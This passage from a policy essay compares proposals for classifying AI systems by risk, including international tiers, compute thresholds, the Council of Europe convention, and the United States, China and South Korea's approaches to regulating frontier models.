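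National regulators, rather than international inspectors, would check the companies. This is meant to protect trade secrets, since international inspectors could tell rivals how a leading model works. Small states could ask the organisation to inspect firms for them, but Trager and colleagues expect the countries with the most advanced firms to carry out their own inspections. Outside scrutiny would therefore be weakest for the most capable models, and the organisation would have to judge from a distance whether a government was being tough on its own leading company.

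### Sorting systems by expected harm or by ability

The International AI Organization's members would still have to decide which systems to regulate. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this for advanced AI, based on a meeting of experts at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Each tier would correspond to a level of expected harm, with precautions chosen in advance. In the paper's example, society might accept a 1% chance of serious harm but not a 5% chance.

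Developers would classify each model repeatedly. Before training, a company would forecast the model's abilities from its planned compute, data and design. A high forecast could oblige the company to protect the model against theft from the first day. Tests during training would show whether the forecast was right. The company would classify the model again after the main training run, and once more after refining its behaviour and adding safeguards. A released model could move up a tier without changing, for instance if somebody discovered a way around its safeguards.

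The classification would use numerical risk estimates where possible. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a criminal group tries to use a model for a major cyberattack, a 10% chance that it gets past the safeguards if it tries, and a 5% chance that the attack then succeeds. The risk of a successful attack is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.1%. A safeguard that halved the group's chance of getting through would reduce this to 0.05%. Regulators could let companies choose the cheapest precautions that bring the risk down to an acceptable level, or require certain precautions in each tier.

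Such estimates can be badly wrong, so Caputo and colleagues add safety buffers. If the limit for a tier were 0.1% and the true risk could be three times the estimate, a company would need an estimate below about 0.03%. Buffers would be larger in higher tiers and where measurement is poor.

The method works best for risks such as cybercrime, where attacks are common and people record them. It is much less useful for loss of control, which has no such record, or for damage to fundamental rights, which may never fit on a numerical scale. For these risks, the proposal is to describe representative scenarios of harm and assess how far a system has moved towards them. If that fails too, the fallback is to test what the system can do. Rights are a central concern of the AI Act's list of sensitive uses, so the method could not replace the EU categories as it stands.

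Like the AI Act, which lets companies choose their own test thresholds, this approach lets a company in a hurry pick convenient figures, since even two honest teams could differ by a factor of ten when estimating a criminal's chance of success. Caputo and colleagues expect the pressure to cut corners to be worst for the most capable systems. They want governments and the public to decide how much risk is acceptable and auditors to check the companies' work, but they do not specify penalties.

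The American nonprofit Future of Life Institute, in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), proposes a simpler test, which counts how many of three qualities a system is strong in (autonomy, generality and intelligence). AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, belongs in Tier 1 because it is strong only in intelligence. OpenAI's o3 belongs in Tier 2 because it was strong in both generality and intelligence, matching human experts at its best tasks.

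Systems with none of the three strengths face no requirements. National authorities must audit Tier 1 systems before release. Developers of Tier 2 systems must register their training and have an approved estimate showing that the risk of major harm is below a set limit. Developers of Tier 3 systems, which have all three strengths, must get approval before training and mathematically prove that the finished system is controllable. A final tier bans any model that uses more than 10^27 FLOP in training, or more than 10^20 FLOP per second when running, until countries agree to lift the limit.

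The proposal has clear labels and demanding duties, and it lets authorities check a system in every country where people can use it. But small differences in ability could have drastic consequences. If a model like o3 became able to carry out long tasks without supervision, it would move to Tier 3, and its developer would need a mathematical proof instead of a risk estimate. The institute describes today's neural networks as unverifiable, so for now Tier 3 would amount to a ban on them. The institute hopes that AI will soon write software that comes with such proofs.

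A state that ignores the standards faces no penalty. The institute argues that uncontrollable AI is most dangerous to the country that builds it, so winning the race would bring only a very brief advantage. If governments believe this, their situation is close to an assurance game, in which trust can replace penalties. A government that thinks it can control the technology would not be persuaded.

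### Four extreme risks and a compute band

In July 2026 the Mumbai think tank Strategic Foresight Group made a narrower proposal in *The Essential Convergence*, calling for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks that would leave most AI regulation to individual countries. The proposal concentrates on four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and irreversible loss of human control over AI.

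Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) describes a proposal for countries to agree on which uses of AI are unacceptable, including AI that enables weapons of mass destruction and AI that could permanently escape human control. A common protocol would set standards for managing other risks, and countries would exchange reports of accidents and near misses. For the most dangerous scientific models, the developer and an independent body would both have to approve a release.

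*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article on the report hosted by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, gives more detail. The compact would cover models that were trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP and whose abilities were well beyond the previous state of the art. Developers would test them for the four dangers before release and report serious incidents within about 72 hours. New York's RAISE Act already sets a similar deadline.

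Compliance would depend mainly on importing countries. Strategic Foresight Group points out that countries with large markets can use certification, procurement rules or compulsory insurance to set conditions for AI, even if they develop none of it. This resembles the International AI Organization's import ban, except that each country would decide for itself and could make exceptions for a favoured supplier. The group also proposes an international insurance facility, on the theory that insurers would demand good safety practices before covering a risky system. However, insurers usually set prices from past claims, and there are no past claims for human extinction or catastrophes close to it in scale.

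The group believes that countries are already converging on these measures. The evidence in the Geneva article includes laws, but also a draft bill, a voluntary American framework, and the policies of a Chinese laboratory and an Emirati company. These documents overlap far more in the risks they identify than in what they require. An agreement to test before release would slow the race only if it also specified which results should stop a release.

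Even the compute thresholds differ more than they appear to. For example, one model might be trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and another with 2 × 10^26.

| Threshold | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| EU: 10^25 | Above | Above |
| South Korea: about 10^26 | Below | Above |
| Strategic Foresight Group: from 10^26 | Below | Above |

Only the EU threshold covers the smaller model. Its developer could launch first in South Korea, without facing the special duties for high-performance AI there, and bring the model to Europe later. All three thresholds cover the larger model, though South Korea and the compact also consider factors other than compute. Strategic Foresight Group proposes a range, and if countries settled on 10^27, the threshold would not cover the larger model either. The example licence from Trager and colleagues would cover both models, and the Future of Life Institute's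 compute ban would cover neither.

A higher threshold also goes out of date sooner. Suppose better methods each year halve the compute needed for a given level of ability. A developer could match today's larger model with 10^26 FLOP after one year and 5 × 10^25 after two. The later model would be just as dangerous but fall below the South Korean figure and the compact's band. An equally capable model would take more than four years to fall below the EU threshold.

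Governments can lower thresholds, but only if they know how efficient training has become. Trager and colleagues imagine a discovery that makes training ten times as efficient. An international regulator would need to know about the discovery to set the right threshold. But the company that made it would want to keep it from competitors, and the company's government might want to keep it from rival states.

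### A treaty without tiers

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an international AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024. Eunews reported that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, wrote at the time that "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global".

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence obliges countries to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, to offer people legal remedies, and to have a framework for managing risks. But it contains no list of high-risk systems and no compute threshold, so two countries could both comply while putting the same hiring tool in different risk categories.

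The convention is especially flexible about companies. Countries must address the risks from private developers, but they can do so either by applying the convention's obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Ukraine chose the second option when it signed, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. The convention therefore gives a developer little assurance that its rivals abroad will have to run any particular test.

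The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, and Albania became the 21st signatory a month later, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Canada, Japan and Israel have also signed. The treaty enters into force only after five signatories ratify it, including three Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards the three. In late June 2026, the Dutch database still listed no date on which the convention would take effect for the EU.

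The five designs supply very different parts of a standard:

| Design | Labels | Duties | Verification | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization | For members to agree | Licences, for example | Audits of states | Trade bans on uncertified states |
| Oxford risk tiers | Expected harm | Precautions for each tier | Reports or outside audits | None specified |
| Future of Life Institute tiers | Abilities and compute | From audits to mathematical proof | National authorities | No approval to train or release |
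| Global Compact | Four risks and a compute band | Testing and incident reports | Shared protocol and importers' checks | Importers can refuse a system |
| Council of Europe convention | None | Remedies and risk management | Oversight among parties | No trade penalties |

The designs could be combined. For example, the International AI Organization could use the Oxford method to set its tiers, and trade bans could give states a reason to enforce them. But each addition gives governments something else to disagree about, which is one reason some people want to start small.

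### Would a narrow standard be easier to share?

Governments would probably find it easier to agree on extreme risks than on the whole EU scheme. They disagree about privacy, policing and how much to protect workers, but none of them wants terrorists to have a new pathogen. A narrow standard would also affect few companies, and most countries have no frontier developer that could lose business. Civil aviation and nuclear safety rules began with limited, practical measures and expanded later, as the Geneva article notes.

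In *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), the think tank Chatham House calls on Britain to use its presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek global guardrails against loss of control over AI. It adds that Britain would need the support of the United States and China.

A narrow standard would also bind the developers of frontier models, who compete hardest, but compliance may be harder to verify. Governments have little reason to hide how a hospital tests its triage tool, while the details of a leading model could help a military rival. Trager and colleagues note that the great powers broadly share an interest in safe aviation and in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but that their interests in AI diverge more. Countries could therefore agree quickly on which models are dangerous and still refuse to let anyone inspect them.

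Because the compact is narrow, it would leave out many harmful systems. It would not cover biased exam scoring, unreliable loan decisions or face recognition unless they somehow became part of one of its four extreme risks. Social scoring, which the EU bans, would still be left to national law. Companies would be as free as they are now to launch ordinary high-risk systems first in the country with the weakest rules.

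A compute threshold could miss some extreme risks. Trager and colleagues mention a molecule-design system that became unexpectedly dangerous after its developers made small changes. Specialised scientific models like this usually need far less compute than frontier models. The compact's requirement for two approvals could cover such models, but only if somebody first recognised the danger and put them on a list.

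Testing before release also comes too late to prevent an accident inside the laboratory. The International AI Organization's licences and the Future of Life Institute's higher tiers address this by regulating development, but governments would have to give up more control over their leading companies. A rule on public releases would also not cover military AI. Strategic Foresight Group worries that AI in nuclear command systems could leave officers less time to notice a false alarm. Trager and his co-authors exclude military AI from their plan because they expect arms control to take longer.

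Trager and colleagues suggest a global minimum standard for the most serious risks and stricter standards among groups of like-minded countries. The EU and its partners could share detailed rules for medical and hiring software, and every country could follow the same few rules for frontier models. The stricter group could keep untested hiring tools out of its own markets, but companies could still sell them elsewhere.

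## The United States and China: the objection from technological leadership

A common minimum standard for frontier models would do little without the United States and China, because their companies build most of these models. Both governments want to lead in AI. American officials have argued openly that regulation, especially regulation designed abroad, would make their country lose its lead.

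### The case for staying ahead

The American case starts with security, because a country with the best AI may be the first to find flaws in an enemy's software and may be better at analysing intelligence and planning military operations. Its companies also sell the products that other countries build on, which gives it more say over technical standards and trade. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", and that authoritarian governments were already using AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects many similar statements from politicians and AI companies. The language had barely changed by June 2026, when Donald Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*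 (White House, 2026), which attributes America's lead partly to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

Officials also worry that rivals would cheat. Suppose both countries promise to test every new frontier model for 13 weeks. If American companies keep the promise but a Chinese company secretly tests for only two weeks, the Chinese company gains 11 weeks. Over four generations of models, it could gain 44 weeks, which might be more than the American lead. According to Abiri, Washington rejects a global pause or strict limits on frontier models because it expects authoritarian competitors to ignore them.

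The remaining complaint is about who classifies the models. A foreign regulator that can declare an American model too risky to sell has power over an American company's income, and might use it to help its own country's companies. The EU bases its maximum fines on worldwide turnover, which includes sales in America. Vance said in Paris that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

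A well-designed standard could meet some of these concerns. Cheating would be much less of a problem if each country could reliably check the other's tests. Under jurisdictional certification, American officials would still be the ones to inspect American companies.

The wish to stay ahead is harder to satisfy, because even a rule that everyone obeys can shrink a lead. Suppose an American company is six months ahead of its Chinese rival, and any model more capable than those already on the market must wait three months for tests. The American company reaches that level first and has to wait, while its rival keeps working on less capable models and narrows the gap to three months. The rival would also have to wait if it ever took the lead, but that would do little to reassure a government that intends to stay ahead.

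### Does speed buy security?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the American position the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a state should put off safety rules until it has won the race. He argues that this makes sense only under three assumptions, all of which he doubts: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow companies down enough to matter, and that being first brings more security than rushing takes away.

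Abiri's evidence on leads comes mostly from comparisons of American and Chinese models. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, an exam that covers dozens of academic subjects, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI and, in 2024, nearly twelve times as much private investment. Abiri attributes this to knowledge spreading quickly when companies publish their models, researchers change jobs and training gets cheaper.

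These figures probably exaggerate how far China had caught up. When two models get close to full marks on a test, the gap between their scores is small even if one is much better at harder work. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written in 2026, still describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as having a clear lead.

Even a short lead may be valuable. Abiri concedes that the sacrifice could be rational if one year of superiority brought decisive benefits, such as a breakthrough in defence. This is more plausible if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and its models let it do 18 months' worth of research in a year, while its rival does 12. After that year, it is 12 months ahead at the rival's pace. Copying would reduce this lead, but a government that expects such a speed-up might still care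 a great deal about a few months.

Fast copying also complicates Abiri's case. If rivals can match any American model within months, the United States gains little by rushing, but holding back alone also does little for safety, because a similar model will soon come out elsewhere. This is a reason to want a rule that covers both countries.

Abiri uses examples from other industries to assess how much rules burden firms. The typical American review of a new drug took 26.6 months before Congress reformed the system in 1992 and 9.9 months from 2012 to 2022. The British financial regulator's "sandbox", where firms try out new products under supervision, cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. Abiri accepts that bad rules do damage. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and affected small banks most.

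Most of this evidence compares good regulation with bad, while the American objection compares regulation with none. A review of 9.9 months is quick for a drug, but the Chatbot Arena gap nearly closed in 13 months. Regulation also caused a serious delay in Abiri's own account of China, where the technology company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months while officials completed a security assessment. Other Chinese developers completed the process in weeks once the paperwork became standard.

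Baidu's experience does hurt the American argument in another way, because it shows that China is prepared to slow its own companies. In January 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, complained that the previous administration had hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same, and added "Obviously not". China had been slowing its companies since 2023, but its assessments were largely about political content, so they don't show that it would delay a model because it could help someone build a weapon.

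Abiri's best argument is that racing can make a country less secure. If its enemies steal or copy an untested model that can find flaws in software, the model may help them as much as it helps the country's own army. If governments also drop checks such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, a terrorist group with a capable model faces fewer obstacles. A country that is first to build an AI more capable than people gains nothing if it can't control that AI.

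This is a good answer to anyone who claims that dropping safety rules generally makes a country safer, though a weaker one to someone who would accept rules but doesn't trust China to follow them. The leadership objection has little force outside frontier and military AI. For example, delaying software for ranking job applicants by a few months probably wouldn't make the United States less secure.

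### What the United States did in the summer of 2026

The June 2026 order was a response to Mythos, a new model that Anthropic had announced in April and described as exceptionally good at hacking. The order directed the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, to develop classified tests of this ability and decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". Those partners would get early access to help protect critical infrastructure, so the public release could come later still. A draft that the White House rejected in May would have allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

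The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licensing of AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls, which are meant for goods and technology going abroad, to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version of Mythos that Anthropic had released to the public. In practice Anthropic had to withdraw both models from everyone, although the Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that Fable 5 had been on sale for three days.

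The government seems to have acted because Amazon reported that someone could get around the model's safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because it was not based on any formal test or agreed threshold. The administration was also in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts, which made its motives harder to judge. Both models returned on 1 July.

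OpenAI faced milder government intervention over GPT-5.6. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company had planned an open launch but changed this at the government's request. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release.

The GPT-5.6 case is unusually clear evidence that a government can delay a frontier model, because the developer said why the release was delayed and what it would otherwise have done. The delay lasted about 12 days, and Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such measures could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors, the same argument the administration had used against regulation.

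### Has the United States built its own risk category?

In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal website Lawfare, Adam Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. His article for the Center for American Progress makes the case in more detail. He argues that OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The centre often criticises Trump, but people with quite different politics have reached the same conclusion. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Fortune (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026) that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

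"Licensing" is not quite the right word for this arrangement, because a company that applies for a licence can normally read the criteria and appeal a refusal. The administration finished its framework for frontier models in early August but did not publish it, and The Information reported in November that officials were still refusing to release details. The legal website Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a new or existing act of Congress to authorise it. OpenAI complied with a request, so nobody outside the company can be sure that it would have refused if Anthropic's models had stayed on sale.

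Still, the United States now has most of the elements of a risk category. It labels some models "covered frontier models" and expects their developers to give the government early access. American officials can test the models themselves, so verification may be stronger than in the EU, where developers evaluate their own. The order contains no penalty, but the export controls served as one. The administration was willing to sort American models by risk itself, which suggests that its main objection is to other governments doing so.

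The American category is a poor basis for a shared one because it covers only hacking and its threshold is secret. Allies can't copy the test without knowing the threshold. Foreign developers can't tell which American models will have to wait, so they have little reason to wait as well.

The framework also treats competitors unequally. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run, and it relies on developers to cooperate. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), one lobbyist said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two advanced open models from China. The release of a closed American model might be delayed 30 days while an equally capable Chinese one came out immediately. American officials had warned that an international rule would bind only the companies that comply, and their own framework has the same weakness.

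### The argument inside the United States

Colorado came closest to adopting the EU's approach. Its law of May 2024 covered "high-risk" systems, defined as AI that plays a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a home. Developers and users had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and users had to assess each system's effects. Legislators delayed the law's start from February to June 2026. In May 2026, before its duties took effect, they replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions, which starts in January 2027.

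Other states have focused on frontier models. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including model theft and events involving loss of control, according to the Geneva article hosted by the GCSP. New York's RAISE Act also requires incident reports. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, partly on the grounds that state laws would help China win the race, but the measure did not become law.

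Congress has also considered federal rules. The law firm Spencer Fane reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft on 4 June 2026. Trahan later co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act. She told Fortune that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

By 4 December there were three major proposals before Congress, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law. All of them would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in how much they would demand of developers:

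| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act would go further than the EU AI Act by requiring approval. The SAFE AI Act could also cover development inside a company, before any release, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and the bill had only one Republican backer.

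On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The request addresses the leadership objection. If the main reason not to slow down is that China might not, governments need a way to slow down together and check that the other side is doing it.

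Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Unlike most release rules, this waiting period would cover models that a company uses only internally.

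Amodei opposes a general pause. In 2023 he told Congress that pausing American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". His newer proposal carries some of the same risk if only the United States adopts it. If an American company had a six-month lead, a 90-day wait could use up half of it, and the next model might require another wait. Whether the risk is acceptable depends on the size of the lead and on whether China can be persuaded to wait too.

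Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. The charge has some merit, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily pay for assessments and house a team of evaluators, while a new competitor may struggle. The leading companies might also welcome a rule that stops others from overtaking them.

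But a motive to support a rule is not evidence that the rule is bad. The waiting period would fall hardest on whichever company had the strongest model, which could be Anthropic, a leading developer. Legislators could also solve much of the problem by exempting companies that don't train frontier models. Sacks's charge is more persuasive against expensive paperwork for every company than against a delay only for frontier models.

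### How China grades risk

China has had binding AI rules for longer than the United States, but it does not have a law like the EU's. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes three sets of regulations. Rules from 2022 make companies register recommendation algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. Rules from 2023 require labels on AI-generated content, and another set from that year requires security assessments for generative AI services that could influence public opinion. These rules give the most weight to a system's power to shape political discussion and treat harm to individual rights as secondary.

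China's rules produce very different results from the EU's categories. In the EU, a general chatbot is mostly subject to transparency duties, while a tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk. In China, a chatbot for the public may need a security assessment, but the 2023 rules on generative AI apply only to public services, so they would probably exclude a ranking tool that a company uses internally.

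China's closest equivalent to a general set of risk categories is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025. Its publishers include TC260, a technical standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration. Experts from universities, laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei helped draft it.

The framework grades risk as low, moderate, considerable, major or extremely serious. The grade depends on the setting in which people use the system, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards.

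The clearest difference between the Chinese factors and the EU's list of high-risk uses is scale. Suppose two companies use the same software to rank job applicants, one for 50 people a year and the other for 50 million. In the EU, both uses are high-risk. Under the Chinese factors, the larger system could get a higher grade because a mistake would affect far more people. A more capable system could also get a higher grade than a simple one with the same purpose, whereas the EU considers capability mainly in its separate rules for general-purpose models.

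The grades are also less settled than the EU's fixed categories, which rest on what *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) calls an abstract risk assessment. The Chinese framework gives factors to weigh and leaves each industry's regulators to adapt them, so a health regulator and a transport regulator could weigh the same factors differently.

The framework is not binding. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) compare it to the American standards agency's voluntary risk guidance, but they expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. China did this with rules for labelling AI-generated content after the framework's first edition in 2024. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites the Asia Society's conclusion that no Chinese regulation formally establishes a classification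 comparable to the EU's.

Work on the grading system is moving more slowly than Sheehan and Singer's expectation might suggest. TC260 began quickly, inviting organisations to help draft a formal standard only ten days after it published the framework. But although it released a draft on 15 July 2026, the public can comment until 13 September 2027, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*. The final version is therefore unlikely to appear before late 2027.

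The three approaches to classification differ in almost every respect:

| | EU: models with systemic risk | US: covered frontier models | China: Framework 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Capability, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Classified tests of hacking ability | Setting, intelligence and scale |
| Duties | Evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents | Early government access, voluntary on paper | Recommended safeguards |
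| Who checks | Developer, with the AI Office able to investigate | NSA and other agencies | Industry regulators, if they adopt it |
| Penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover | None in the order; export controls in practice | None |

The Geneva article describes more agreement than this. It reports that TC260's framework has a special tier for advanced systems near 10^26 FLOP of training compute, close to the threshold in the Obernolte-Trahan draft. Neither SESEC nor Sheehan and Singer mention such a tier, and training compute is not among the grading factors they list. The article's claim is therefore weak evidence that the two countries are settling on a common threshold.

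The United States and China share some fears. The Chinese framework warns that AI could help terrorists obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also says people should keep the final decision at critical stages, and suggests "circuit breakers" to shut a system down in an extreme situation. This could be the start of a common list of extreme risks. But control of political content has driven China's binding rules so far, and Sheehan and Singer expect that to remain the priority. They also think the framework is mainly for Chinese regulators and companies and doesn't lay the groundwork for an international agreement.

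China's leaders have their own version of the leadership objection. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. Abiri argues that Beijing loosened its 2023 rules on generative AI to avoid slowing its companies. The final version dropped the draft's general licence requirement but kept the controls on content. China supports international principles for AI but warns against any framework that could hold back its own progress. Each country can therefore cite the other as a reason to reject binding limits.

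### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese leaders discussed AI at two meetings in the autumn of 2026. Their officials had been preparing for some time. In May the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). If a model escaped its developer's control in one country, the other government might hear of it through this channel early enough to protect its own networks. But the channel doesn't oblige anyone to test a model before release.

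Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's official account said AI should remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). These separate descriptions of the talks do not commit the two countries to the same thing.

Bessent went further, saying that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military AI* (November 2026), found no such agreement in any written statement released after the meeting. The leaders may still have an understanding, but other officials can't hold either side to unpublished wording.

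Even if it were put in writing, the promise would do little about a race to release frontier models. It concerns only military decisions, and it would let either country deploy a new military system as early as it liked. It would also be very hard to verify, because even an officer who has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by an AI system is, in a sense, involved in the decision.

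## South Korea, Vietnam and Brazil: the objection from national prosperity

Most governments have no lead in AI to protect. Those that object to EU-style rules usually do so because they want economic growth and expect some of it to come from AI. Laws with risk categories nevertheless took effect in South Korea and Vietnam in 2026, and Brazil's Senate has approved a similar bill. Each country borrowed different parts of the EU's scheme.

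### Growth first

The complaint begins with the timing of the costs, because a company has to assess risks, test its system and write documentation before it earns anything from the product. In an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, Anda Bologa contrasts this with Britain and Japan, where companies can release a product and monitor it as they go. Bologa overstates the burden by saying that European start-ups must pay auditors before launch, since most providers of high-risk systems can assess themselves, although self-assessment is also expensive.

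Much of this cost is the same however many customers a product has. Suppose compliance costs a company €250,000, in line with the EU estimates for a firm of 50 people. With 5,000 customers, that is €50 each, which the company can probably add to the price. With 100 customers, it is €2,500 each, and the company may drop the product. The same duty is therefore a greater burden for a start-up than for Google. It is also a greater burden in a small country than in a large one if each country requires its own paperwork.

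CEPA warns that if Europe alone imposes strict rules, capital and talent may shift to more permissive markets. A government outside Europe could see this as an opportunity to attract that capital.

Countries that import most of their AI also worry that foreign companies may not sell there. When Vietnam was preparing its rules, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, said that too little time to prepare "could deter market entry and limit the benefits of AI investment" (reported in Le, 2026, *Vietnam's New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control*).

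A poor country may reasonably accept risks that a rich one would refuse, because losing access to AI can itself do harm. Suppose a rural clinic has no radiologist, and a program that reads X-rays makes more mistakes than a radiologist would. A rule that delays the program by a year may protect patients in a city hospital with plenty of specialists, but in the clinic it means another year in which nobody reads the X-rays.

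This objection is much weaker for frontier models. A start-up in Hanoi or São Paulo is very unlikely to train one, so a rule that covered only these models would barely affect it directly, though it might have to wait longer for foreign models.

### Can rules help to sell AI?

Supporters of regulation reply that clear rules can attract buyers. A hospital that can't judge a triage tool may buy none, or buy the cheapest, and a test that everyone recognises would let a careful company show that its tool is better. Testing can also prevent failures that cost more than the tests. A few more weeks of testing might have saved iLuda, a South Korean chatbot that its developer suspended in January 2021, within weeks of its launch, because it had used abusive language. Lee (2026) recounts the case in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a paper for the Stimson Center, an American think tank.

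The evidence on both sides is thin. One failed chatbot doesn't show that regulation pays for itself, and the industry's predictions of lost investment come from companies that would have to comply. Rohit Kumar, who told Le that companies should get used to complying with different countries' AI rules, also has a financial interest, because he runs a business that helps them do it. Neither side has given figures for how much investment a country gained or lost because of an AI law.

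*South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide by the US Commercial Service, which helps American exporters, says that Korea "remains attractive" despite its new law. This is weak evidence against the fear that companies will leave. But the guide credits the government's combination of regulation, support for industry and a transition period, so it doesn't show that the law's duties themselves attract companies.

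The reply also depends on clear rules. A company that can't tell which category its product belongs to has to pay for legal advice and still can't reassure its customers. South Korea's first year suggests clarity is hard to achieve.

### South Korea: three classes and a small fine

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act sets special duties for three classes of AI, which can overlap.

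High-impact AI is South Korea's closest equivalent to the EU's high-risk systems. The term covers AI that may significantly affect human life, physical safety or basic rights and is used in a sensitive area, such as energy, health care, education or public decision-making. According to *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, companies that offer such systems must manage risks, explain results as far as technology allows, protect users, ensure human oversight and keep records. A company must decide before launch whether its system is high-impact, and it can ask the science ministry to confirm its decision.

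Companies that offer generative AI must tell users in advance that a product uses AI and label its output. The rules are stricter for images, sound and video that people could easily mistake for real. This class covers far more products than the other two.

The third class is for the most advanced systems, which Korean officials call high-performance AI. The criteria include training compute above 10^26 FLOP, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. Operators must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents and send their findings to the ministry. The compute threshold refers to the total number of operations in training, although some English accounts give it in operations per second, a measure of computer speed. The ten thousand chips that could reach the EU threshold in about 12 days would take about 116 days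 to reach the Korean one.

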